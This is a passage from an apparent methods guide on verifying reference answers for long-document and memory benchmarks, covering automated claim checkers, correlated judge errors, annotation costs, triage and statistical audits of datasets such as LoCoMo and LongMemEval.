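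The verdict depends on strong implication, a version of the ordinary reader's standard. Metropolitansky and Larson used a prompt with a stricter phrase, "necessarily true", to build their book test set. Readers had already labelled claims from earlier summaries of the same novels, so a model checked whether an accepted old claim made a new one necessarily true. People reviewed the matches, and 48 percent of the new claims got their labels this way. Strong implication was still enough under this prompt. For example, the claim that villagers and a prosecutor believe Altha used her powers to make John Milburn's cows trample him counted as support for the claim that she is accused of his murder. By either standard, the ferry answer "no" should pass and T3, which claims that Mara crossed without a ticket, should fail.

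The test set, FABLES+, consists of the 734 claims from the new summaries of FABLES books. The published rates imply that 96 of the claims used in this comparison were unsupported:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 82.8% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 96.4% | 70.8% | 83.6% |
| Search for 15 similar passages, then judge | 83.3% | 69.8% | 76.5% |
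| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.7% | 60.4% | 69.0% |
| AlignScore | 73.6% | 61.5% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole book | 90.3% | 31.2% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole book | 98.7% | 17.7% | 58.2% |

VeriTrail's advantage over the search for similar passages is about eight points. This is the fairest comparison, because both methods used GPT-4o and the same prompt for the verdict. Its advantage over the whole-book judges is much larger, but those judges were different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the method alone.

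Tracing may contribute less to this result than VeriTrail's name suggests. Metropolitansky and Larson ran a test on six of the books in which they kept the tracing but replaced the sentence-by-sentence selection of evidence with a search for similar passages. Accuracy (macro-F1) fell below that of the plain search. Tracing did help for news articles. A builder whose model drafts straight from the document has no intermediate texts to trace, but can still use the selection step, which seems to matter more for books.

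The same subset was too small to establish how much text each selection prompt should contain. Metropolitansky and Larson tried between 20 and 320 sentences. For the books, 160 gave the best overall scores, and they suggest that very long prompts make the model overlook evidence. But with 320 sentences, the model caught the most unsupported claims, 29 of 31 compared with 28 at 160, and scored lower overall because it rejected more sound ones.

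At *q* = 1, checking a claim from a book with VeriTrail cost $0.90 using GPT-4o and $0.09 using Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with $1.65 for a human annotator. Even the GPT-4o version made elementary mistakes. It accepted that a character was eager to see "her husband Harry", although the evidence showed only that she was eager to see Harry, not that they were married. It also rejected a correct claim that the stories of three women in a novel are connected, because the links are subtle and scattered through the book. VeriTrail is particularly weak on claims about absence. If the model selects no sentences, the program automatically returns "not fully supported", so a true claim that nobody asks Mara for her ticket could fail because there is no sentence to select.

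### Testing a checker with planted errors

A builder can measure a checker's weaknesses by inserting known errors into correct answers and counting how many the checker catches. The result depends heavily on the kind of error. In the tests described earlier, models caught most of the altered details in summaries but a much smaller share of the swapped pages in court citations.

Detecting an error is also easier than identifying its type. *InFi-Check* (2026) finds that even GPT-5 struggles with fine-grained error types. The type matters because a builder has to delete an invented detail, such as a suitcase, but can fix a jump in reasoning by adding the missing premise.

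A useful test would contain perhaps 50 invented details, 50 unsupported inferences and 50 missing premises. Even then, a checker that caught 40 of the 50 errors of one kind could have a true catch rate from about 67 to 89 percent. The errors should also differ from those used to train the checker. MiniCheck was trained on errors that GPT-4 wrote, so a test with similar errors would probably overstate its catch rate.

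Planted errors are also limited because the drafting model did not make them. A model may easily detect a change from "five" to "six" and still repeat its own misreading of S2.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose that a set of drafts contains 100 faults and that each of two checkers misses 20. If their misses are independent, the second checker will miss 20 percent of the faults that got past the first, and only 4 will get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20 will get past both and the second check will have added nothing. For two checkers with the same miss rate *m*, and a correlation ρ between their misses,

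share missed by both = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2, a correlation of 0.2 gives about 7 percent and a correlation of 0.56 gives 13 percent.

The number of ungrounded answers that get past two judges depends on how often both miss the same ones. Among the FACTS judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 35 of the 68 ungrounded answers and GPT-5 missed 22. If their misses were independent, about 11 would get past both, but the published accuracy of each judge is consistent with any number from 0 to 22.

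Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such overlap on a related task, choosing the better of two responses. They compared each judge's choices with reference labels and calculated the correlation between the judges' errors. They then converted the average correlation ρ̄ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ̄)

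Five small open models, each used with two different prompts, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, barely better than their average of 92 percent.

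Part of that high correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that chooses correctly appears to make the same error. Suppose 5 percent of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 3 percent of the pairs. Each judge will then appear to be wrong 7.7 percent of the time, and these apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.59. Wrong labels alone could therefore produce a correlation as high as the one for the three strong judges. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels and found that the correlation hardly changed, but the values they give are for the ten weaker judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels have little effect.

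Other evidence also points to shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of judge, prompted language models and "decision models". The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even with more reasoning effort. The study lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible explanations, but its data could not separate them.

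Builders often choose a checker from another company, hoping to avoid shared mistakes, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question more often when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. However, Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between strong judges from different companies as between three Gemini models. Combining strong judges with weak ones made their errors more independent, but a vote of the mixed group was right 91.5 percent of the time, less often than a vote of the three strong judges, so a checker with more independent errors is useful only if it doesn't make too many of them.

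None of these correlations come from checking claims against long documents, so a builder needs to measure the correlation on their own data. Planted errors work well for this because their labels are certain. The builder runs both checkers on the same set of planted errors and counts the ones that both miss. The builder still needs to compare the result with errors that people have found in real drafts, since those show the mistakes the drafting model tends to make.

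### Judges of their own work

The overlap is likely to be greatest when the checker is also the writer. A model that answers "yes" to the ferry question because it assumes ferries sell tickets on board may assume the same when it checks the answer. It may also favour text that resembles its own, a tendency called *self-preference*. Cheng and colleagues use two judges for this reason, citing earlier work that found models biased towards their own outputs.

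Averaging two judges reduces such a bias but doesn't remove it. In the FACTS Grounding results, the four highest scores went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from the two companies that supply the judges. But the two lowest scores also went to OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The ranking could reflect some self-preference, or those companies may have made the best models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human ratings of the same answers.

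A model that judges its own answers alongside those of other models does not always rank itself first. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) had three models count unsupported answers from several systems, including their own, and none of the three ranked itself first. Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 31 unsupported answers among its own and 29 among o3-mini-high's, while the other two judges ranked Gemini first. In the same comparison, a vote of three judges was usually better than a single judge, but o3-mini-high alone beat the vote on one set of questions.

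Builders should still avoid self-checking where they can, because a biased checker produces reassuring scores that nobody can interpret. In the benchmark by Majurski and Matuszek, Llama-4-Maverick scored the answers of all the drafting models, including its own, from 1 to 10. Drafting models of a reasonable size averaged above 9.5. For Llama's own items, a score that high could mean either that the answers were correct or that Llama missed its own mistakes when checking. Llama also saw each drafting model's justification along with the answer, which could have swayed its scores for the other models too. It is better to give a different model the question and source text first, record its answer, and only then show it the reference answer.

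### Source texts the checker already knows

Models from different companies have usually been trained on the same famous books. If the drafting model adds a true detail about *Moby-Dick* that isn't in the excerpt, the checker may approve it because the detail was in its training data too. VeriTrail made a similar error with news articles, despite instructions to use no outside knowledge. It accepted a claim that NVIDIA works with other "tech giants" partly because Oracle "is generally considered a tech giant", which the articles did not state.

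One remedy is to use documents about things that don't exist. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 17,954 documents about imaginary people, places and events, each about 1,000 words long. Other workers saw only a summary of each document and wrote five questions about it. A third group answered from the full document and marked the paragraph that contained the answer. Because the question writers had not seen the full text, about 20 percent of the questions had no answer in it, so the collection can also test whether a model speculates when the answer is missing.

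Monteiro and colleagues found that all the models they compared did better on TriviaQA, whose documents cover real and widely known facts, than on RepLiQA. They take this as a sign that models rely on memory more than on reading. Memory is a plausible cause, but the size of the gap doesn't measure its effect cleanly, because the questions differ too. Answers were also scored by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that a model reproduces, and RepLiQA's writers could add details to their reference answers. A model that gave the right name but omitted those details would lose points for reasons unrelated to memory.

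To test a checker this way, a builder could plant errors in the answers to questions about invented documents. No checker can remember the date of the attack on the imaginary Greenfield University, so it has to find the date in the text or guess. RepLiQA came out in stages to delay its use in training, but its last part was scheduled for June 2025, so newer models may have trained on all of it and remember the answers. Builders now need new documents, and much longer ones if the checker will work on novels or annual reports.

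Invented documents remove one cause of shared error, but two models can still misread an unfamiliar sentence in the same way.

### How the problem, the writer and the checker interact

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied what makes a model's answer easy or hard to check. Fifteen models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, some of which involved short passages. Each model then judged solutions from all fifteen without seeing the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues rated a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, and balanced right and wrong solutions where possible. They found three patterns:

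- On easier problems, checkers accepted more of the right solutions. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions they caught.
- Wrong solutions from stronger writers were harder to catch.
- Checkers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but mainly on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems the advantage levelled off, and on the hardest ones extra ability helped only above a certain level.

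A builder who switches to a better drafting model can't assume that the old checker will catch the same share of mistakes. Suppose a weaker model makes 20 mistakes in 100 drafts and the checker catches 80 percent of them, leaving four. If a stronger model makes 8 mistakes but the checker catches only half, four still remain. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in practice with two Gemma models of 9 and 27 billion parameters. The accuracy gap between the models shrank by 76 percent after GPT-4o filtered their solutions.

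Zhou and colleagues used short problems with objective answers, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to long documents, where a checker must also find the evidence. The patterns still matter for benchmarks like LongBench Pro, which use strong drafting models and favor difficult items. Strong writers make errors that are hard to detect, and checkers reject more correct answers on difficult items. The study also found that replacing a weak checker with GPT-4o helped little when the writer was strong or the problem was very hard. For such items, a benchmark builder may gain more from having a person read for an hour than from using a more expensive judge.

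## Checking many long documents

Checking 1,000 items at an hour each would take one person about six months of full-time work, and an hour isn't nearly enough to read a 200-page report. Builders of large benchmarks therefore have to decide what people read.

### What makes the cost grow

The cost depends on the number of items, the length of the documents, the number of claims in each item and the number of people who judge each claim. If everyone reads the document before judging the claims,

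hours = readers × (documents × hours to read one + items × claims per item × hours to judge one)

Longer documents add only to the reading, whereas a second reader doubles everything. A budget for 1,000 items about 200-page documents might rest on these assumptions:

- **Reading:** eight hours per document. A page in *XL-DocBench* averages about 770 tokens, so 200 pages come to roughly 115,000 words, read at 250 words a minute.
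- **Claims:** five per item, the average number of facts that annotators recorded per question for Feng and colleagues.
- **Judging:** three minutes per claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators took 294 hours to make 5,856 such judgements, looking through up to ten web pages for each.
- **Readers:** two for every claim.
- **Pay:** $20 an hour. Kim and colleagues paid $200 to $250 per book for about ten hours' work.

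| Items per document | Documents | Full reading | Cited passages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16,500 hours, $330,000 | 500 hours, $10,000 |
| 4 | 250 | 4,500 hours, $90,000 | 500 hours, $10,000 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,140 hours, $22,800 | 500 hours, $10,000 |

Feng and colleagues have about four questions per document, and at that rate reading the documents in full takes nine times as long as checking the cited passages. The last column depends heavily on the three minutes allowed for each check. Annotators for REVEAL, a collection of labelled reasoning steps, needed five to ten minutes per step, which would raise the 500 hours to between about 830 and 1,670.

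The table also shows how much a builder saves by asking more questions about fewer documents. *NovelQA* (2024) describes a benchmark on very long novels that took this further. Its annotators chose novels they had already read and typically wrote 20 to 30 questions about each, for $1.11 to $1.39 per question. The whole annotation cost around $3,500, because nobody had to be paid for the reading. Annotators are unlikely to have already read documents such as annual reports, though, and a benchmark with 40 documents covers a narrower range of texts than one with 250. A second reader for the same book is also hard to find, and Kim and colleagues considered finding one for every book in their collection unfeasible.

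### Evidence pointers and document trees

The figures in the cheapest column apply only if the checker knows where to look. An *evidence pointer* gives the page or passage that should support a claim. *XL-DocBench* describes how to produce these pointers from a document tree, in which each leaf is a page and each higher node holds a summary of the section below it.

A model reads the summaries of several branches and proposes a question that should need all of them. A second model acts as judge and tries to answer the question with one branch removed at a time. If *U* is the set of chosen branches, the question survives only if

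for every branch *u* in *U*, the judge cannot answer from *U* without *u*.

Suppose the ferry sentences were scattered through a 200-page history of Harwick, with the sailing times in chapter 2, Mara's diary in chapter 9 and the office hours in an appendix. Without the appendix, the judge could not tell whether the office had closed, so the question needs that branch. The pipeline then works down the tree, rewriting the question with details from the lower sections. Finally, it splits the question into *atomic support checks*, small questions that each concern one fact, with a short answer and a rule for verifying it. For the ferry item, they might be:

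1. When did Mara reach the quay? Half past five on Sunday (page 141).
2. When does the office close on Sundays? At five (page 188).
3. Where else could she buy a ticket? Nowhere (page 188).

Given candidate pages, an expert can open two pages instead of 200. In *XL-DocBench*, experts had about nine candidate pages per question, around 3 percent of an average document, and could also consult the rest. They answered each question again, marked the supporting pages and quotations, and repaired or removed ambiguous items.

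The branch test compares the chosen branches only with one another, so it could miss a page in another chapter that might answer the question alone or cancel the answer. Models also overlook relevant pages. When Feng and colleagues asked systems to name the evidence pages for their answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named 90 percent of the pages that people had marked, and GPT-5.4 named 72 percent. If omissions were independent, a system that names 90 percent of the pages would name all three for only 73 percent of the questions that need three. A drafting model that starts from known pages should do better than a system that has to find them.

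Pointers to supporting pages also don't show whether there is contrary evidence elsewhere in the document. Schimanski and colleagues tried to catch such evidence with a search. Their program first asks a model whether the answer is correct given the passages used to write it, then adds the five passages in the document most similar to the question and asks again. This may find a second table with different figures, but it can miss a footnote worded differently from the question. Schimanski and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee an answer is valid for the whole document.

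The test was useful for older questions that people had written. Together with two other quality tests, it rejected 58 percent of the pairs from nine existing collections. Two thirds of the rejected pairs failed the test with added passages. Many of their questions had been written for one excerpt, such as one about the types of audit fees "in the table". That question has no single answer in a full report with dozens of tables. Schimanski and colleagues describe their filters as conservative, so these figures probably overstate the number of bad questions.

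Builders can also save work by testing difficulty before the expert review. *XL-DocBench* dropped another 585 items after expert verification, mostly because they were too easy. Testing difficulty first would have spared the experts from checking those easy items. This order need not leave more wrong answers. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 drafts, nine wrong answers remain in either order, but people check only 425 items if the difficulty test comes first. This assumes that they catch wrong answers equally well among hard items.

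### Questions that cited passages cannot settle

Cited passages alone cannot show that something never happens, and they cannot settle a count or a first occurrence either. These examples imagine a whole novel about Mara:

| Question | What cited passages can establish | What the checker still has to read |
|---|---|---|
| When does the ticket office close? | The stated hour | Any passage that might change it |
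| How many ferries does Mara miss? | At least the number cited | The whole novel, for others |
| When does she first meet the clerk? | No later than the cited page | Every earlier page |

Words such as "only", "largest" and "last" create the same problem. So does the answer "the text does not say", which is a claim about every page.

Chen and colleagues label each of their 25 task types by whether it requires the full document or only part of it. Fourteen types, covering 840 of the 1,500 items, require the full document. The full-document label doesn't exactly match what a checker has to read. For example, it includes questions that combine a few facts from different documents, which a checker can often verify from the cited facts, as well as finding every spelling error in a document, which a checker can verify only by reading all of it.

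Some builders avoid the questions that take the most work to check. The drafting prompts for *XL-DocBench* forbid questions that only ask for a count. The benchmark still has 218 items where the correct response is that the documents don't contain the required support. Each has a note on the missing condition, so the expert at least knows what to search for.

Leaving out questions that people can't check from citations makes a benchmark less work to check, but also easier for models. The models that Chen and colleagues compared scored 7 to 11 points lower on full-document tasks than on the others. A builder who leaves such questions out will therefore report higher scores and miss one of the things that systems do worst.

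### Fixing the answer before the question

Counts and absences are much easier to handle if the builder has a complete list of the relevant facts before anyone writes a question. In *KG-QAGen*, Tatarinov, Kannan and colleagues (2025) made such lists for 170 credit agreements, the contracts that set out the terms of large loans. Annotators marked seven kinds of detail, including organisations, their roles in the loan, people, their positions, and addresses, and recorded which person belonged to which organisation. A program turned these annotations into a *knowledge graph*, a network of entities joined by labelled links.

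The program then fills question templates and gets the answers by querying the graph. For example, one question is who is Vice President and Treasurer, but not CEO, of the company at a given address. The query finds the company at that address, collects the people who are both Vice President and Treasurer, and removes anyone who is also CEO. Tatarinov and colleagues produced 20,139 question-answer pairs from 170 agreements averaging 84,000 tokens, or about 118 pairs per agreement. People annotate each document once, and producing more questions of the same kind then takes almost no extra work.

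The query guarantees that the answer follows from the graph, which rules out invented names and jumps in reasoning, but the graph may still not match the contract. If an annotator overlooks that Jane Smith is Treasurer as well as Vice President, every question about her positions, the company's treasurer or people who hold one post but not the other may have a wrong answer. Correcting that one label fixes all of those answers. Tatarinov and colleagues had annotators clean the labels in two further rounds, each time on documents they had not seen.

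Some faults can remain after cleaning because they come from the annotation rules. In many agreements, one person signs for a parent company and several related borrowers. The rules link each person to a single organisation, so the stored answer may name only the parent. A system that correctly lists all the companies would then lose points.

The method also limits which questions can be asked. A graph of people, companies and addresses cannot answer questions about interest rates or what happens if the borrower defaults, which are probably the first things a lender would ask about. More elaborate templates soon have too few matches, because few people in a contract hold three distinct positions.

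*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes a system, RIKER, that needs no annotators because it generates the documents from facts chosen beforehand. RIKER first fills a database with invented landlords, tenants, rents and sales agents. Templates then turn these facts into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, with variations in wording and layout. No language model writes any of the text. The same sales agent can appear in all three kinds of document, so a question can draw on more than one kind.

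RIKER's database lists every fact that the documents contain. A query can add up the rent on all of a landlord's leases, and the sum is right if the templates printed the facts correctly. RIKER also includes questions about people whose names were deliberately left out of the documents. Any specific answer to such a question is a fabrication, and proving this doesn't require searching hundreds of documents.

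The query must still match the meaning of the question. One of Roig's examples asks how many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024. A lease that ended on 10 July was active for the first ten days of the quarter. Whether it counts depends on how the programmer wrote the query, and a careful reader could interpret the question the other way.

Because scoring needs no people either, the method can run at a scale that human checking would not allow. A follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open-weight models on 172 billion tokens. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19 percent of the questions about missing facts. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested invented answers to more than 10 percent of them.

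RIKER sacrifices realism. Its largest collection contains 637 documents totaling about 200,000 tokens, or roughly 300 tokens each. A system has to find and combine entries from many short forms, but never has to follow an argument or a plot through a long text. Roig also notes that the documents contain no scanning errors, contradictions or specialist jargon.

He claims only that success on RIKER is necessary for success on real documents. Results were stable across four collections he generated with the same settings. Scores for the two strongest of the four models he tested varied by 1.5 percentage points, and scores for the weakest varied by 6.1. But this test compares only generated collections, so it doesn't show how well the scores predict performance on real leases.

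### Triage

For questions about real documents, a benchmark builder can save reviewers' time with *triage*. Automatic checks clear or flag each item, and people then read the flagged items and a sample of the cleared ones.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. The automatic check misses 20 percent of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 15 percent of the sound ones:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
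|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Cleared | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| All drafts | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

People read all 215 flagged drafts and 100 of the cleared ones, chosen at random. If they overlook one faulty draft in ten and never reject a sound one, they catch 72 of the 80 flagged drafts that are faulty and miss 8. The random sample contains two or three of the 20 faulty drafts among those cleared, and people catch about two. About 26 of the 926 items left in the benchmark are then faulty, or 2.8 percent.

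If people had read every draft, 10 faulty items would have passed, or 1.1 percent. Triage lets through 16 more but reduces the number of drafts each person reads from 1,000 to 315. Checking five claims against cited passages takes 15 minutes per draft, so each person spends 79 hours instead of 250.

The random sample serves mainly to show whether the automatic check misses more faults than the builder assumed, and it removes few faults itself. To remove more, the builder can make the check stricter. If the check missed only 10 percent of faulty drafts but flagged 40 percent of sound ones, people would read 550 drafts, 235 more than under the original settings, and about 17 faulty items would pass, about eight fewer. Keeping the original settings and adding 235 drafts to the random sample would remove only about five more faults.

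The example optimistically assumes that people catch 90 percent of the faults the program missed. People and the program may both accept a fluent but wrong solution trace. If people caught only half of the missed faults, they would find about one in the sample, and the builder might conclude that the automatic check was better than it is.

*Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) reports costs for a benchmark in which people reviewed only the cases that automatic stages had not confidently resolved. The review took 32 students 455 hours over about two and a half months. The model calls cost about $3,200, more than the roughly $2,500 spent on paid review, but some of the reviewers were volunteers. At $20 an hour, all 455 hours would have cost $9,100. With this design, people never see the automatic stages' confident mistakes unless the builder also has them check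 a sample of the cleared cases.

Triage works poorly for questions about how many times something happened, what happened first, or what never happened, because a program that looks for supporting passages will approve an incomplete count if every entry is genuine. The builder could have people check all such items, but they would have to read each document in full. For one hundred of these questions, each about a different 200-page document, each reader would need about 800 hours, ten times as long as all the reading in the first triage example. A builder without that much reading time would do better to ask such questions about generated documents than to accept the items based on their citations.

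## Errors that remain after checking and what they do to scores

Every method of checking misses some faulty items, and the benchmark's builder doesn't know how many. The builder can estimate the remaining error rate by re-examining a random sample of the finished items, with a margin of error that depends mainly on the sample size.

### What a sample can establish

Chen and colleagues audited 300 of LongBench Pro's 1,500 items and judged 97.3 percent of the reference answers fully correct, so about 8 had a fault. At that rate the whole benchmark would contain 40 faulty answers. Another sample of 300 might have turned up 4 or 13, though, so the estimate needs a range. A common choice is the Wilson interval. For *k* faults among *n* sampled items, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

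[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 8 faults in 300 items, the interval runs from 1.4 to 5.2 percent, or about 20 to 78 faulty answers in the benchmark. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give 0.8 to 4.5 percent, but it works badly when faults are rare. If the sample contains no faults, it gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the whole benchmark is certain to have none.

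A random sample with no errors puts an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the true error rate, where *n* is the number of items sampled. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If that rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* items are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean sample of 300 items therefore suggests an error rate below about 1 percent, and a clean sample of 30 suggests only that it is below about 10 percent.

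*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) describes a small test that missed errors found in full runs. Chanhnourack develops Archivist, a program that finds relevant passages in long chat histories and passes them to a language model, which uses them to answer questions. Before adopting a new configuration of that model, Chanhnourack tried it on 60 control questions, 58 of which the old configuration had answered correctly in both of its full runs. The new configuration turned no right answer into a wrong one. In two full runs of 500 questions, however, it scored 15 and 9 points lower than the old one and wrongly answered about 3.4 percent of the questions that the old one had answered correctly. By the rule of three, 60 results without such an error only limit the error rate to about 5 percent. At a true rate of 3.4 percent, a sample of 60 shows no such errors about 13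 percent of the time.

The same limit matters for anyone who reports scores on parts of a benchmark. LongBench Pro has 25 task types, and Chen and colleagues spread their sample evenly, so each type had about 12 audited items. Even if all 12 were sound, the error rate for that task could be as high as 22 percent. (The rule of three gives 25 percent, because it is less exact for small samples.)

None of these intervals allows for faults that the auditor overlooks, and a larger sample would not correct this. If the LongBench Pro auditors missed a quarter of the faults in their sample, the 8 they found would imply about 53 faulty answers in the benchmark instead of 40.

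### Regrading every item

The audit in *RealCompanion*, from October 2026, covered all 1,533 items in the main part of that benchmark. Each item starts from a message that a real person sent to an AI companion. A series of stages, most of them run by models, identifies what the message refers to, looks for the earlier messages it depends on, writes a reference reply and records the reasoning behind these steps.

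A model that had built none of these labels regraded every item. Its first instructions misdescribed the reference replies to messages that open a conversation, and gave no guidance on groups of messages written by the companion. With corrected instructions, the number of items with a major finding fell from 952 to 633, but the number flagged for a problem of substance fell only from 459 to 443. The two rounds agreed on the substance flag for 1,434 of 1,530 items (kappa about 0.85). The substance flags therefore depended little on the faulty instructions, though this doesn't show that they were right.

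People then compared flagged items with the conversations and confirmed a defect in between half and three quarters of the items, depending on their type. They also read 119 items that the model had not flagged and found no faulty reply or reference. By the rule of three, this puts an upper limit of about 2.5 percent on the rate of such faults among unflagged items.

That limit is the largest share of unflagged items that could be faulty, but the model could have missed a larger share of all the faults. About 1,090 items were unflagged, so up to 27 of them could be faulty. If 220 to 330 of the flagged items had real defects, those 27 would make up 8 to 11 percent of all faulty items.

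The builders regenerated 19 reference replies, removed an unsupported part from another 129, rebuilt 30 items entirely and left 108 unchanged after checking them again. They also withdrew 67 of the original 1,600 items. For 30 of these, anonymising the conversations had removed the message or its context, and for 16 the builders could not find support for the reference reply. They marked another 17 items as disputed but kept their labels so that readers could judge for themselves.

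In a final check, a model compared every remaining reply with the recent conversation and the cited messages. It disagreed with 7 of the 1,533 replies, or 0.46 percent. The builders regenerated two and kept the other five after reading the evidence. The 0.46 percent describes the benchmark after repair, so it doesn't measure how often the original process made mistakes. The check covered every item, so the rate has no sampling error, but the model could still have missed faults.

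The written reasons were much worse than the replies. The auditing model flagged 395 items because the first stage's reasons did not justify that stage's conclusion about where the necessary information was. Most often, the first stage had claimed that something was missing from the recent messages when it was there. People checked 40 of these flags and confirmed 34, and they found no fault in 50 unflagged reasons. If the same proportion of all 395 flags is correct, about 22 percent of the reasons are wrong (18 to 24 percent, allowing for the sampling of flags). *RealCompanion* gives the figure as close to a fifth.

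The replies could still be sound because a later stage checked the evidence against the conversation without relying on these reasons. The bad reasons matter mainly to a developer who trains a model on them.

The benchmark's other part, a set of 3,312 written questions about the same conversations, did far worse in its audit. To protect the participants, the builders had a model rewrite every message, which changed some facts. Questions written before this step kept the old facts, so a question might ask about a Tuesday when the cited message now gave Wednesday. The auditing model found defects in the content of 51.3 percent of the questions. Rewording them against the cited messages reduced this to 39.2 percent, and replacing some of those still defective brought it to 28.8 percent.

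These percentages come from a model's verdicts. If people had confirmed half to three quarters of those verdicts, as they did for the replies, between 14 and 22 percent of the final questions would have real defects, still far more than in LongBench Pro. The cause is easy to overlook because a question can be sound when its writer finishes it. A builder who later edits, shortens or anonymises the source text has to check every item about it again.

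### Wrong reference answers in LoCoMo

penfieldlabs, which found the unsupported Ferrari in LoCoMo, went through the reference answers to 1,540 questions and judged 99 of them wrong, or 6.4 percent. It describes three types of error: facts that the conversations don't contain, mistakes about dates, and statements attributed to the wrong speaker. It gives a count only for the speaker errors, of which there are 24. In one of the date errors, someone mentions "last Saturday" on a Thursday and the key gives a Sunday, which anyone can check with a calendar.

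A system that answered every question correctly would match 1,441 of the 1,540 reference answers, so penfieldlabs puts the highest possible score at about 93.6 percent. This assumes that the program scoring the answers rejects every correct answer that conflicts with a wrong key. But LoCoMo's usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 62.81 percent of the deliberately wrong but on-topic answers that penfieldlabs gave it. It rejected about 89 percent of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted most vague answers. If it also accepted 11 percent of correct answers that conflicted with a wrong key, a perfect system would score about 94.3 percent.

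The auditor, Penfield, has disclosed that it works on its own memory system, so it may benefit from doubts about a benchmark on which competitors advertise their scores. But it published all 99 errors with its scripts, so others can check them. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes the audit as reproducible and points to an open report of the problem in LoCoMo's repository.

*LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate from a separate count. Three annotators checked how a model had scored several memory systems on LoCoMo, consulting the full conversations where necessary and settling disagreements by majority vote. In the process, they identified 19 wrong reference answers among 314 questions, or 6.1 percent. The errors were of familiar types: the wrong person, the wrong date or an unsupported claim about time.

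The 314 questions concern the last two of LoCoMo's ten conversations, so this is a second opinion on part of the same key rather than new evidence from other questions. At penfieldlabs' rate, one would expect about 20 errors among them. The close match is reassuring, but the two audits may have flagged different answers. A comparison of the lists would also help to estimate how many errors both missed, using a method that ecologists apply to animal populations:

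total errors ≈ (errors on list 1 × errors on list 2) / errors on both lists

Suppose penfieldlabs flagged 20 of the 314 answers. If 15 of these were also among the 19 Yu and colleagues found, the estimated total would be about 25 errors, with one still undiscovered. If the lists shared only 8, the estimate would be about 48, with 17 still undiscovered. The method assumes that the auditors find errors independently. If both tend to notice the same obvious ones, the estimate is too low.

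An error rate of 6 percent matters most for the best systems. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) lists the company's own system at 92.5 percent on LoCoMo. If Mem0 used the same 1,540 questions, about 116 of its system's answers were marked wrong, and wrong reference answers could account for as many as 99 of those. The score would then be of very little use for measuring the system's own mistakes. But differences in set-up can affect scores much more than errors in the answer key do. Yu and colleagues measured only 45 percent for the open-source version of Mem0 on their 314 questions, with Qwen3-32B writing the answers.

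### Mistakes by auditors

Auditors also misread source texts. Chanhnourack tested Archivist on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, and listed eight reference answers that seemed doubtful. The original report, from September 2026, classed two of them as plainly wrong, including the answer "$720" to a question about spending on workshops over four months. That total includes a $500 fee, which the original report claimed was nowhere in the evidence.

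When Chanhnourack searched the released text again, he found the fee in the user's words, "I paid $500 to attend." The revised report of October 1 moves this answer to the debatable cases and counts only one plain error. It is still disputed whether the workshop falls within the four months. The user describes it in the past tense, but the date given in the conversation is mid-March, and the question is dated February 26.

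This is the usual risk in claiming that something is absent from a long text. A search for "500" would have prevented the mistake. The one remaining plain error is quick to verify, because the key gives 15 weeks as the time between two events that are 81 days apart.

Chanhnourack chose all eight answers from questions that one system, using the model Grok 4.6, had failed. Correcting only these answers would also tend to favour that system, because the list could not include any wrong reference answers that the system happened to match. Chanhnourack acknowledges this and leaves the main scores unchanged. An auditor can avoid this bias by examining a random sample without knowing how any system answered.

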